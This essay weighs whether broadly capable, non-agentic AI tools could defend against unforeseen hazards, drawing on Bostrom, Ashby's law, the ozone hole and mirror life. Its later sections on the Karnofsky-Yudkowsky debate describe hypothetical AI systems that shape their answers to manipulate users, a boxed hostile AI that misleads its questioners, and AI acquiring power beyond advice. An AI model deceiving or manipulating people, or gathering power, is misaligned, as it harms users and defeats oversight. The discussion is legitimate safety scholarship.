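# Can general-purpose AI without agency protect against unforeseen hazards?

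## The argument that only general intelligence can meet unforeseen hazards

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that produces an answer, a forecast or a design when someone asks for one, and people decide what to do with the result. An AI agent chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal it is given. Since the early 2010s, researchers have disagreed about how much of the benefit of advanced AI people could get from tools alone, without building agents that might act against them.

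Protection against disaster is one of those benefits, and perhaps the hardest for tools to supply. Some dangers, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, are well known, and governments can prepare for them one at a time. Presumably there are others that nobody has thought of. Several writers argue that only general intelligence can cope with those, because a specialised defence works only against the dangers its designers anticipated. Some of them conclude that humanity needs superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Others think that broadly capable tools, directed by people, could provide much of the same protection. The disagreement matters because some of the people who hope superintelligence will protect humanity also rank it among the worst dangers.

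### Hazards, foreseen and unforeseen

Much of the vocabulary for very large dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The term global catastrophic risk is broader and covers anything that could seriously damage human well-being across the world, including disasters from which civilisation would recover.

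People usually learn to handle dangers such as floods and epidemics by living through a few and working out what went wrong. Bostrom pointed out that trial and error is futile against an existential risk, because there is no second trial. A defence has to work the first time, which is difficult when nobody knows what the danger will be.

A novel hazard is a danger whose kind or mechanism nobody foresaw, so nobody prepared a specific defence. Whether a hazard is novel depends on the date. The atomic bomb was a novel hazard from the standpoint of 1900, but a new strain of influenza is not one today, because health agencies expect new strains and keep laboratories ready for them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes how absurd it would once have sounded that two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to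 carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. Without relativity, particle physics and the mathematics of chain reactions, the idea looks impossible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, insisted that the bomb would never go off.

### Kinds of AI

A narrow AI handles one task or field. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the world's best players but could do nothing else. A general-purpose system is a single model that people can use across many fields, including for some tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Most such systems today are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and then apply to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.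 Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its outputs. For example, a model might attempt a programming problem many times, and the training procedure would then make it more likely to repeat whatever produced working code.

An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to achieve a goal. If someone asks for flights to Lisbon, a tool returns a list, while an agent compares the fares, buys a ticket, and rebooks if the airline cancels. Both can use the same foundation model, which is one reason the boundary between them is harder to draw than this example suggests.

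Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, except those, like noughts and crosses, where people are already close to the best possible performance. His definition concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without having goals. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the expectation of such systems to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then quickly surpass human intelligence. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

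### The argument in four steps

The case for general intelligence as a defence, or the generality argument for short, runs as follows:

1. Some hazards are of a kind that nobody can foresee.
2. A narrow defence covers only the kinds of hazard that its designers foresaw.
3. So a defence against novel hazards needs general problem-solving ability.
4. So it needs superintelligence.

This four-line argument is a reconstruction from several writers. Each supplies some of the steps, and a few would reject other steps.

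The first step of the argument comes from Bostrom (2002), who divided existential risks into four classes, ranging from sudden extinction to a slow decay of everything people value. He gave each class a catch-all entry for unforeseen risks because he thought it would be foolish to feel confident of having imagined every significant one. The physicist David Deutsch supports the same view with an argument from principle. New technologies come from new knowledge, and nobody can predict the content of knowledge that nobody has yet created. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a reason to expect novel hazards soon. They argue that AI able to do research would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, and their list of destructive technologies that might result ends with "technologies we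 haven't yet concretely anticipated". To convey the pace, they compress the years 1925 to 2025 into a tenth of the time, which leaves about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of a bomb.

This step seems right, but it does not settle how much of the total danger is unforeseen. Bostrom listed eleven ways humanity could suddenly go extinct, roughly from most to least probable. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and "something unforeseen" came seventh. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but it implies that the proposed protector was more likely to cause extinction than the unforeseen hazards it would protect against.

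The mousepox case gives some support to the second step. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mouse numbers, accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected. Vaccination was a narrow defence that had worked well against mousepox until then, but half of the vaccinated mice died too. Even so, the step is too strong, because quarantine and protective masks work against many diseases that nobody has described yet, and a mask has no intelligence. Bostrom himself recommended disease monitoring and rehearsed quarantine against both natural and engineered pandemics. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that any fixed set of defences leaves some kinds of hazard uncovered and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

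The best support for the third step comes from Deutsch, who told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics can make it impossible to create more. On this view, a novel hazard is a problem we do not yet have the knowledge to solve, so a defence must include the ability to create that knowledge. *Book Review*, an online essay on Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), describes his view of how knowledge grows. People conjecture explanations, others find faults in them and offer rivals that fix those faults, and the process continues indefinitely. Deutsch uses the word "person" for any entity that produces explanatory knowledge.

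Human beings are persons by that definition, so they already have the general problem-solving ability that step three calls for. Deutsch's argument therefore doesn't support the move from step three to step four. If creating knowledge is what matters, the questions about any new hazard are whether people can create the right knowledge in time and what would help them do it faster.

### The case for superintelligence

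Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the fullest case for the fourth step. In a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) compared humanity to a person who does not age but would still die eventually, because small annual risks add up. If the chance of extinction in any year is p, the chance of surviving N years is (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a millennium, and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years. For even odds of lasting a million years, p has to be about one in 1.4 million.

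Yudkowsky thought that human institutions, given their historical mixture of wisdom and foolishness, would never achieve such a figure. He also thought that some challenges would be too hard, because natural challenges are not matched to people's abilities. His example was a tenth-century peasant who needs a cure for tuberculosis. He concluded that the alternatives probably "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct", though he granted that the argument had logical gaps. In the same chapter he called the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence probably the most dangerous risk of all.

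Bostrom bases his version of the argument on the many other risks that superintelligence would reduce. In 2002 he wrote that this made it especially worth promoting. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up research, which would shorten the delay between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the arrival of defences against it. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up this passage as an argument for hurrying AI to stop runaway self-replicating machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom went further and expected asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics to be "virtually eliminated" as risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests that an aligned system (one whose goals fit human interests) might counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers.

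*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, explains that Bostrom still largely disliked fast progress in computer hardware, because he judged the risk of remaining in the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition. MacAskill and Moorhouse are even more doubtful about the fourth step. They accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the coming problems, but they expect others to arrive before it does.

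### What the last step adds

The first three steps give a reason to want breadth, meaning a defence that can work on problems in any field. The word "superintelligence" adds a second property, ability far above the human level. Writers who rely on the word usually also have a third in mind, that the system acts on its own initiative. In Bostrom's 2014 account, superintelligence both designs and deploys the countermeasures against natural disasters.

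A system can have one of these properties without the others. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, distinguishes them in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his long essay *Keep the Future Human*. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous without being general or especially capable. A small language model is general, but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo is highly capable in one field. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Steps one to three do not require all three together.

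Yudkowsky's peasant is the obvious example for closing the gap in the case for ability above the human level, but it also supports the case for better tools. The researchers who found streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis, in the 1940s were presumably born no cleverer than the peasant. They had microscopes, laboratories, the germ theory of disease and one another. Their success is an argument for more knowledge and better instruments, and good tools supply both. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that it took about a thousand years, during which a great many peasants died. That answer has force, but it makes superintelligence necessary only if people with good tools would be too slow, as they may well be for some hazards.

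Yudkowsky's survival arithmetic applies over very long periods. He allowed that humanity as it is might last another decade or even another century. If so, his argument is compatible with relying on tools for several decades while people learn how to build something stronger safely. It would favour building superintelligence now only if the annual risk were already high or rising fast.

The case for autonomy is weaker. In 2002 Bostrom named two services, policy advice and faster research, and a system could provide both while leaving the decisions to people. He also listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, so he did not treat superintelligence as the only one. Someone might argue that people would decide too slowly or that their institutions would ignore good advice. These are serious objections,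 but they are claims about people and organisations, and they don't follow from the premise that some hazards are unforeseen.

Nielsen expects superintelligence of any kind, obedient or not, to speed up science and so hasten the discovery of a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, simple procedure that lets a small group do catastrophic damage. Some of these recipes might be almost impossible to defend against once found, however intelligent the defender. The only protection then would be never to develop the branch of science that leads to them. A defender that speeds up science may therefore add to the novel hazards it has to meet. Powerful tools may do the same, to the extent that they also speed up science.

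### The middle path and its six premises

A middle path between narrow tools and autonomous superintelligence is to rely on broadly capable AI that has no goals of its own and that people direct. Someone who takes this path accepts step three of the generality argument but not step four. For example, a foundation model might help virologists read the literature and propose mechanisms for an unfamiliar disease, while scientific models predict how candidate drugs would behave. The virologists would choose what to test, and governments would choose what to deploy.

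Four writers have done most to develop the idea. Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that Yudkowsky's institute had neglected the option of building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which plans a route that the driver can take or ignore. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together provide very broad capability with no single system in charge. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and several colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in 2025. It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals. Aguirre wants governments to bar autonomous superintelligence and thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" if they have only tools.

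Not all advocates of the middle path draw the line at agency. Some of Drexler's services would act within their bounded tasks, and Aguirre's "Tool AI" can include systems with some autonomy, provided that engineers can state the probability that a system will exceed its limits and justify that figure. Most advocates therefore hold a somewhat looser position than the strict form of the middle path, which allows no agency at all.

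For the path to protect anyone against novel hazards, six things have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the chances are surely not independent and several of the premises come in degrees (a response that arrives somewhat late still saves some lives). But it shows why agreeing with the general idea is not enough to conclude that the path would work.

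1. *Novel hazards call for general problem-solving, but not for one mind that does everything.* If only a single unified intelligence could connect the pieces of a new problem, a team of people with excellent tools would fail however good the tools were.

2. *Broad capability is possible without agency.* Perhaps original research requires a system to pursue aims of its own, for instance in deciding which experiment is worth running next. In that case a tool would be weakest in the work that a novel hazard demands most.

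3. *General models cope with problems unlike their training data.* No training set contains worked solutions to a hazard that nobody has imagined. A model that knows a great deal but can only repeat familiar patterns would be broad without being any use here.

4. *People can direct the response in time.* Each human decision takes hours or days, and some hazards may not allow that. When MacAskill and Moorhouse speed up the Cuban missile crisis tenfold, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

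5. *Tools would stay tools.* A user can connect a model to software that carries out its suggestions, and a company may earn more from a system that finishes the job than from one that explains how to do it. A government in an emergency would have its own reasons to take people out of the loop.

6. *The remaining dangers are smaller than those of the alternatives.* A tool that helps a virologist could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Aguirre's own answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe", and he limits it to tools about as capable as the best systems at the time he wrote. The comparison also has to count whatever disasters might happen while humanity goes without a superintelligence that could have prevented them.

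## What an unforeseen hazard demands of a response

The first premise of the middle path is that responding to a novel hazard takes general problem-solving, but doesn't require one mind that does everything. Whether that is right depends on what people have to do between the first sign of trouble and a working defence, which varies a good deal with how unfamiliar the hazard is.

### Degrees of novelty

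The least demanding unforeseen hazard is a new instance of a known kind, such as a new strain of influenza. Virologists already know how influenza spreads and how to make vaccines against it, so most of their work is adapting existing vaccines to the new strain.

A new kind of hazard, such as mirror life, can also do its damage through a familiar mechanism. Many molecules come in mirror-image left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. It might grow and infect people much as ordinary bacteria do, but immune defences might largely fail to detect it because they depend on molecules fitting together.

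Sometimes nobody knows that the mechanism exists. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They believed that lithium-7, one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, would stay inert, but it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers understood the physics as well as anyone alive, so expertise alone is a poor guarantee against this kind of surprise.

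The last case is an opponent who adapts. In 1942 German submarines began to carry receivers that picked up the radar of Allied aircraft. In 1943 the Allies brought in radar with a much shorter wavelength, which the receivers could not detect. Both sides understood radio well, but each solution gave the other side a reason to create a new problem.

There are no sharp boundaries between these degrees, but they affect which part of the response is hard. With influenza, scientists have done most of the diagnosis before the outbreak begins. After Castle Bravo, the main task was working out what had happened. An adaptive opponent changes its methods in response to each defense, so the defender has to keep diagnosing and responding.

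### How varied a defence has to be

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and early control theorist, calculated the minimum number of different responses a defender needs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The source produces a disturbance, the regulator sees it and responds, and a fixed table gives the outcome of each combination. The regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcomes within a small acceptable set, as a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range. Ashby assumed that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the response is the same, so the regulator cannot succeed by responding the same way every time.

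Suppose D has 64 disturbances and R has 8 responses. A particular outcome can occur at most once under each response, so it can account for at most 8 of the 64 disturbances. R therefore cannot get the number of distinct outcomes below 64/8 = 8. To hold everything to a single outcome, R would need 64 responses. Ashby called the general result the law of requisite variety and wrote it with logarithms:

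V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. In base 2 the example becomes 6 − 3 = 3, which means 2³ = 8 outcomes. This is the best case, and there would be more outcomes if the table didn't allow so few or the regulator chose its responses badly.

The law seems to favour the generality argument, because nobody can prepare a separate response for every possible hazard. But Ashby also considered tables in which one response leads to the same outcome for as many as k disturbances, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by log k. If k is 4 in the example, the 64 disturbances could produce as few as 2 outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, calls this sort of passive reduction "buffering". Masks and quarantine buffer against disease. Much of fire safety,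 on which Nielsen reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year as of 2014, is also buffering, since a wall that doesn't burn is useful however the fire started. Broad defences that need no intelligence reduce how much problem-solving anyone has to do.

Having many responses doesn't help if the regulator can't tell which one to use. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to carry information limits how well it can regulate. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and each division's manoeuvres have a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can deliver a total of 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of what complete regulation would take. The general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

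R stands for the whole response system, which could be a thermostat or a health service with its staff, laboratories, AI models and vaccine stocks. This matters for the middle path because Ashby's proof does not require all the variety to be in one mind. A general-purpose model could help by adding a response to the table after the disturbance has arrived, which a fixed set of defences cannot do. But only responses the system can carry out count, so a model that designs a thousand vaccines adds little if the factories can make only one of them. And if every decision goes through a small committee, the committee may become the bottleneck, like Ashby's general.

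Ashby stressed that his law follows from the arrangement of the table, so no new device could overturn it. It would apply to a superintelligence too. But it can't be used to calculate a figure for real hazards, because nobody can list unforeseen dangers in a table.

### Anticipation and resilience

If nobody can list the dangers, keeping general resources may be better than preparing for particular dangers. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting specific dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He thinks resilience is usually the better strategy.

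Wildavsky (1979) had already drawn the contrast in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He observed that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the money and skill it would need for the one it missed. It also hands safety over to large organisations, whose uniform response is "likely to be as wrong as it is late". He recommended a variety of energy sources. Solar power was worth developing but might prove vulnerable to a change in climate, and nuclear power could cover that gap. He would have limited nuclear power, however, if it had looked likely to dominate.

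Broadly capable AI fits this idea of a reserve quite well, since people can turn it to problems that its developers never considered.

The obvious objection to relying on resilience is Bostrom's point that some harms would leave no survivors to recover. In his letter, Wildavsky responds to a related suggestion that a prudent person would avoid the worst risks first. He argues that any risk assessment already weighs how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is. In his view, someone who finishes the assessment and then says "let's be conservative" is just protecting a policy they already preferred.

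This complaint is reasonable for familiar risks, where experience gives some idea of the probabilities, but much weaker for a novel hazard that might kill everyone. Nobody has good probabilities for such a hazard, and Wildavsky's main reason for tolerating errors, that people learn from them, no longer applies. He conceded part of this. His letter allows for specific defences against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and his book accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The disagreement is therefore over how many hazards justify an exception, which is difficult to settle for hazards nobody has identified.

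### The response loop: ozone depletion

People dealing with an unfamiliar hazard have to notice it, diagnose the cause, devise a response, test it, deploy it, and revise it when it proves incomplete. They usually go through this response loop more than once. At any stage, they might lack knowledge, a design, a decision or the means to act. The repair of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, is a good example of this loop because scientists documented it thoroughly.

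In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy ozone. But they expected a gradual loss, and nobody predicted that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica would disappear every spring.

Noticing this took decades of routine measurement. British scientists had monitored Antarctic ozone since 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over their Halley station was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) compared this result with models for a latitude of 30° north. Researchers had concluded from these models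 that ozone would change little for at least another decade, and many people had accepted such results as estimates for the whole globe. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Jonathan Shanklin recalls that even he did not see the implications at first and thought the loss was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica". Satellite records soon showed that the October ozone minimum had fallen by 40% between 1979 and 1985.

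This stage mainly required instruments and people willing to keep using them at a remote station for almost thirty years. Someone also had to judge that a strange reading was real. An AI model might have helped with that judgement, but if it had learned only from the atmospheric models of the time, it would presumably have made the same mistake as everyone else.

Diagnosing the ozone loss was a problem of knowledge. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others thought that changing winds were moving ozone around, or that solar activity was producing nitrogen oxides that sank into the ozone layer. The known chlorine reactions were too slow to explain so large a loss. In 1986, *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, proposed that two fairly harmless chlorine compounds were reacting on the surfaces of cloud particles and setting off the destruction. This mechanism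 also fitted separate measurements of nitrogen compounds. But a different surface reaction gave similar ozone losses, so modelling could not settle the details. Four specialists at four institutions did this general problem-solving as a group, and they had to combine chemistry with meteorology.

Scientists tested the diagnosis in August and September 1987 by flying a research aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments measured chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose sharply. The scientists had to design the right measurement, but they also needed an aircraft that could fly at about 20 kilometres and pilots willing to take it over Antarctica.

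Devising a remedy meant finding substitutes for CFCs and testing them for toxicity and flammability. It also meant designing an agreement that governments would accept, since no country wanted to bear the cost while its competitors carried on as before. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the diagnosis was complete and before the aircraft team had published its results. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and governments tightened it as the evidence improved.

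Deployment needed authority and industrial capacity. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, and manufacturers had to change what they made. Recovery was still going to be slow, because more intelligence applied to the treaty would not have removed the chlorine already in the air. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 scientific assessment which found that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

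The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, ranked the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, largely because of an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak.

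The remedy has needed several revisions. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too, and WMO expects this agreement, the Kigali Amendment, to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that these emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

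Scientists know about this gap, so closing it is mostly up to governments and factory owners. Finding the next gap will again take measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. Better AI would not replace the measurements lost when monitoring stations close.

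### Mirror life: a hazard described before it existed

Ozone depletion was slow enough for people to find the damage and then repair it. With mirror life, scientists have tried to go through the early stages of the loop before there is anything to observe. In 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror organisms could endanger other life, and the wider field has since taken up the question, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to 30 years, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND.

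The scientists noticed this hazard by reasoning, without any falling measurements to explain. They combined what biologists knew about immunity, ecology and the chemistry of mirror molecules, and worked out what a self-reproducing mirror organism might do. The relevant facts were scattered across fields and many were already in print, so a broadly capable research assistant could help most with this kind of work.

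Testing the danger of mirror bacteria is much harder than testing was for ozone. Researchers can study individual mirror molecules, which do not reproduce, but making a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would create the hazard. Analysis alone therefore cannot remove all the uncertainty. A more capable AI might reduce it, but people would still have to decide without a direct test.

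The main remedy is not to build the organism, which depends more on wide agreement than on new technology. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone considers creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea". Yet *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that preventing it is proving harder than that consensus would suggest. Mirror molecules might make better medicines, so somebody has to decide where useful research should stop. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes how some scientists are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. General problem-solving can help to set a sensible limit, but it can't make every laboratory respect that limit.

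Mirror life shows that people can identify at least some previously unforeseen hazards through thought alone, before the first disaster. This is the best answer available to the objection that resilience fails when there is no second chance. The case does not show that foresight usually works, because people know about the hazards that someone described in time and those that did harm, but not about those that no one has foreseen and that have not yet done harm.

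### Where AI tools fit in the loop

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes speeding up three groups of AI applications to reduce existential risk. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people identify problems and possible strategies. Coordination tools help groups agree on a strategy, for instance by finding compromises or checking that parties keep to a treaty. Risk-targeted tools help carry out the strategy for a specific danger. Examples include automated AI safety research, stronger information security and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

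Epistemic tools help mainly with noticing a hazard, diagnosing it and starting to devise a response. In the ozone case, they might have helped someone search for possible cloud reactions or question whether a model for one latitude should be applied to the whole globe. For mirror life, people could use them to look for further dangers that follow from published facts.

Coordination tools are useful between devising a response and deploying it, and again when the response is revised. A negotiating tool might have helped governments find terms for the Montreal Protocol sooner, and a verification tool might now help them trace leaks from chemical plants. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that such tools could also help a small clique gain power, or lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them. They suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems might even enforce parts of a treaty.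 That would go beyond the strict middle path, because the system would act on the world, not only advise people.

Risk-targeted tools cover much of devising, testing and deploying, but nobody can build a tool for a particular danger before knowing what the danger is. Pathogen monitoring is a partial exception, since it might pick up a virus that nobody has seen before. For most novel hazards, these tools won't exist until someone completes the diagnosis, and then people will need to build them quickly. That is a good argument for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to a new task without starting from nothing. Some preparation is still possible before then. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend making institutions ready to adopt important applications, and a health agency that already knows how to use and check an AI model should be better placed to respond to a disease that nobody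 has imagined.

Diagnosing a hazard and devising a response depend most on general problem-solving. So does noticing a hazard from indirect evidence, as with mirror life. Noticing a physical change also needs instruments, and testing needs laboratories or aircraft as well as ideas. Deployment depends mostly on authority and physical capacity, and revision involves all of these again. The first premise therefore looks right for both cases, since teams of specialists did the general thinking and no single mind had to carry out every step. The evidence is weaker for faster hazards. People had decades to respond to ozone depletion, but Nielsen points out that new threats may arrive as fast as technology develops, while society-wide defences often have to wait for institutions to act.

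Superintelligence would probably shorten the stages that consist mainly of thinking, but it would still need instruments, factories and the power to change what governments and companies do. Anyone who expects it to meet those needs by itself assumes that people will give it that power or that it will acquire it, which is a much larger assumption than that it will be good at solving problems.

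## What makes a capable system an agent or a tool

The second premise of the middle path is that AI can be broadly capable without being an agent. Testing this premise requires a definition of an agent, and writers disagree on one. Some ask whether a system can act, some whether it has goals, and others how long it works without supervision, so the same system can be a tool by one test and an agent by another.

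### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Karnofsky gives the simplest account in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. An agent calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D, and then executes A. A tool makes the same calculation but, instead of executing A, summarises the result for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate outcomes, and which other actions would score well. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one.

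On this account, a tool can be as intelligent as an agent because both do the same calculation, which is the difficult part. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, spoke its answers as a contestant, but it could also list its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky's intuition was that calculation and execution would be separable in any kind of intelligence, though he wasn't highly confident of it.

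Karnofsky also argued that a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not be instructed to use its output to achieve anything. He contrasted such a tool with a hostile AI that people lock in a box and force to answer questions, which would have every reason to mislead them.

Some of Karnofsky's critics pointed out that a system may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is a form of action. He answered that a tool treats its data set as fixed. If more data would help, it can show the user what to collect and why. He would also allow it a few safe, predetermined actions, such as running a Google search, and people could add others once experience showed that they worked as intended. This concession is sensible, but it makes the boundary between tools and agents a matter of degree,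 because a tool that fetches its own data already takes some actions.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, from the same year, argues that a planner's output can be dangerous even if a person carries it out. Suppose a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Scientists who ask why may be unable to verify even that the protein would fold as predicted, so they have to trust the system's answer. Today they could check the fold with a separate AI model such as AlphaFold, but they would still need laboratory and clinical tests to find out what the protein does in a patient. People can test a drug without understanding it, so the protection in this example comes from the tests, and a person who merely approves the plan adds very little.

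One remedy is to require plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would create a new problem because the system would have to choose its explanations by predicting how they would change someone's beliefs. In an example he borrowed from an online commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and removes the disease at no cost. Rewarding the system for good outcomes instead of accurate reports doesn't solve the problem either, because it might then tell the user something false if believing it would lead to a result the system scores highly.

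The protein example and the disease example describe different dangers. The system that recommends the protein may be honest but wrong, or its summary may leave out a side effect that matters to people. The system that answers the patient chooses its message for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's design can avoid this second problem if the system optimises only the plan and displays it according to fixed rules. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, proposes such a tool, which would not model how its own advice would affect the world. The commenter grants that writing the rules would be difficult. Yudkowsky's reply shows one reason why. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer would be a search tree of billions of possible move sequences.

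Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software runs as a tool. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Karnofsky may still be right that programmers could separate advice from action in all these cases, but programmers often have good reasons not to.

### Oracles, services and guaranteed limits

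*Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains how he distinguishes oracles from genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

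Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. An oracle might therefore be a tool, or it might be an agent that can pursue its own goals only through its answers. Karnofsky's two instructions don't distinguish these possibilities very well, because both kinds of oracle display their results and leave the action to people. Bostrom also thought each kind of AI could more or less imitate the others. For example, an oracle can supply blueprints for something a genie would build.

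Drexler is less concerned with whether a system acts than with avoiding a single system that pursues open-ended goals across every field. In the arrangement he calls Comprehensive AI Services, each service delivers a particular result, such as translating a document or driving someone across town, with limited resources and time. Some services could develop new ones. A service that drives a car is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but Drexler would accept it because its task ends when the passenger arrives. The weakness of his approach is that one service could keep assigning bounded tasks to the others in pursuit of a distant aim, and the whole arrangement might then behave like the agent he wants to avoid.

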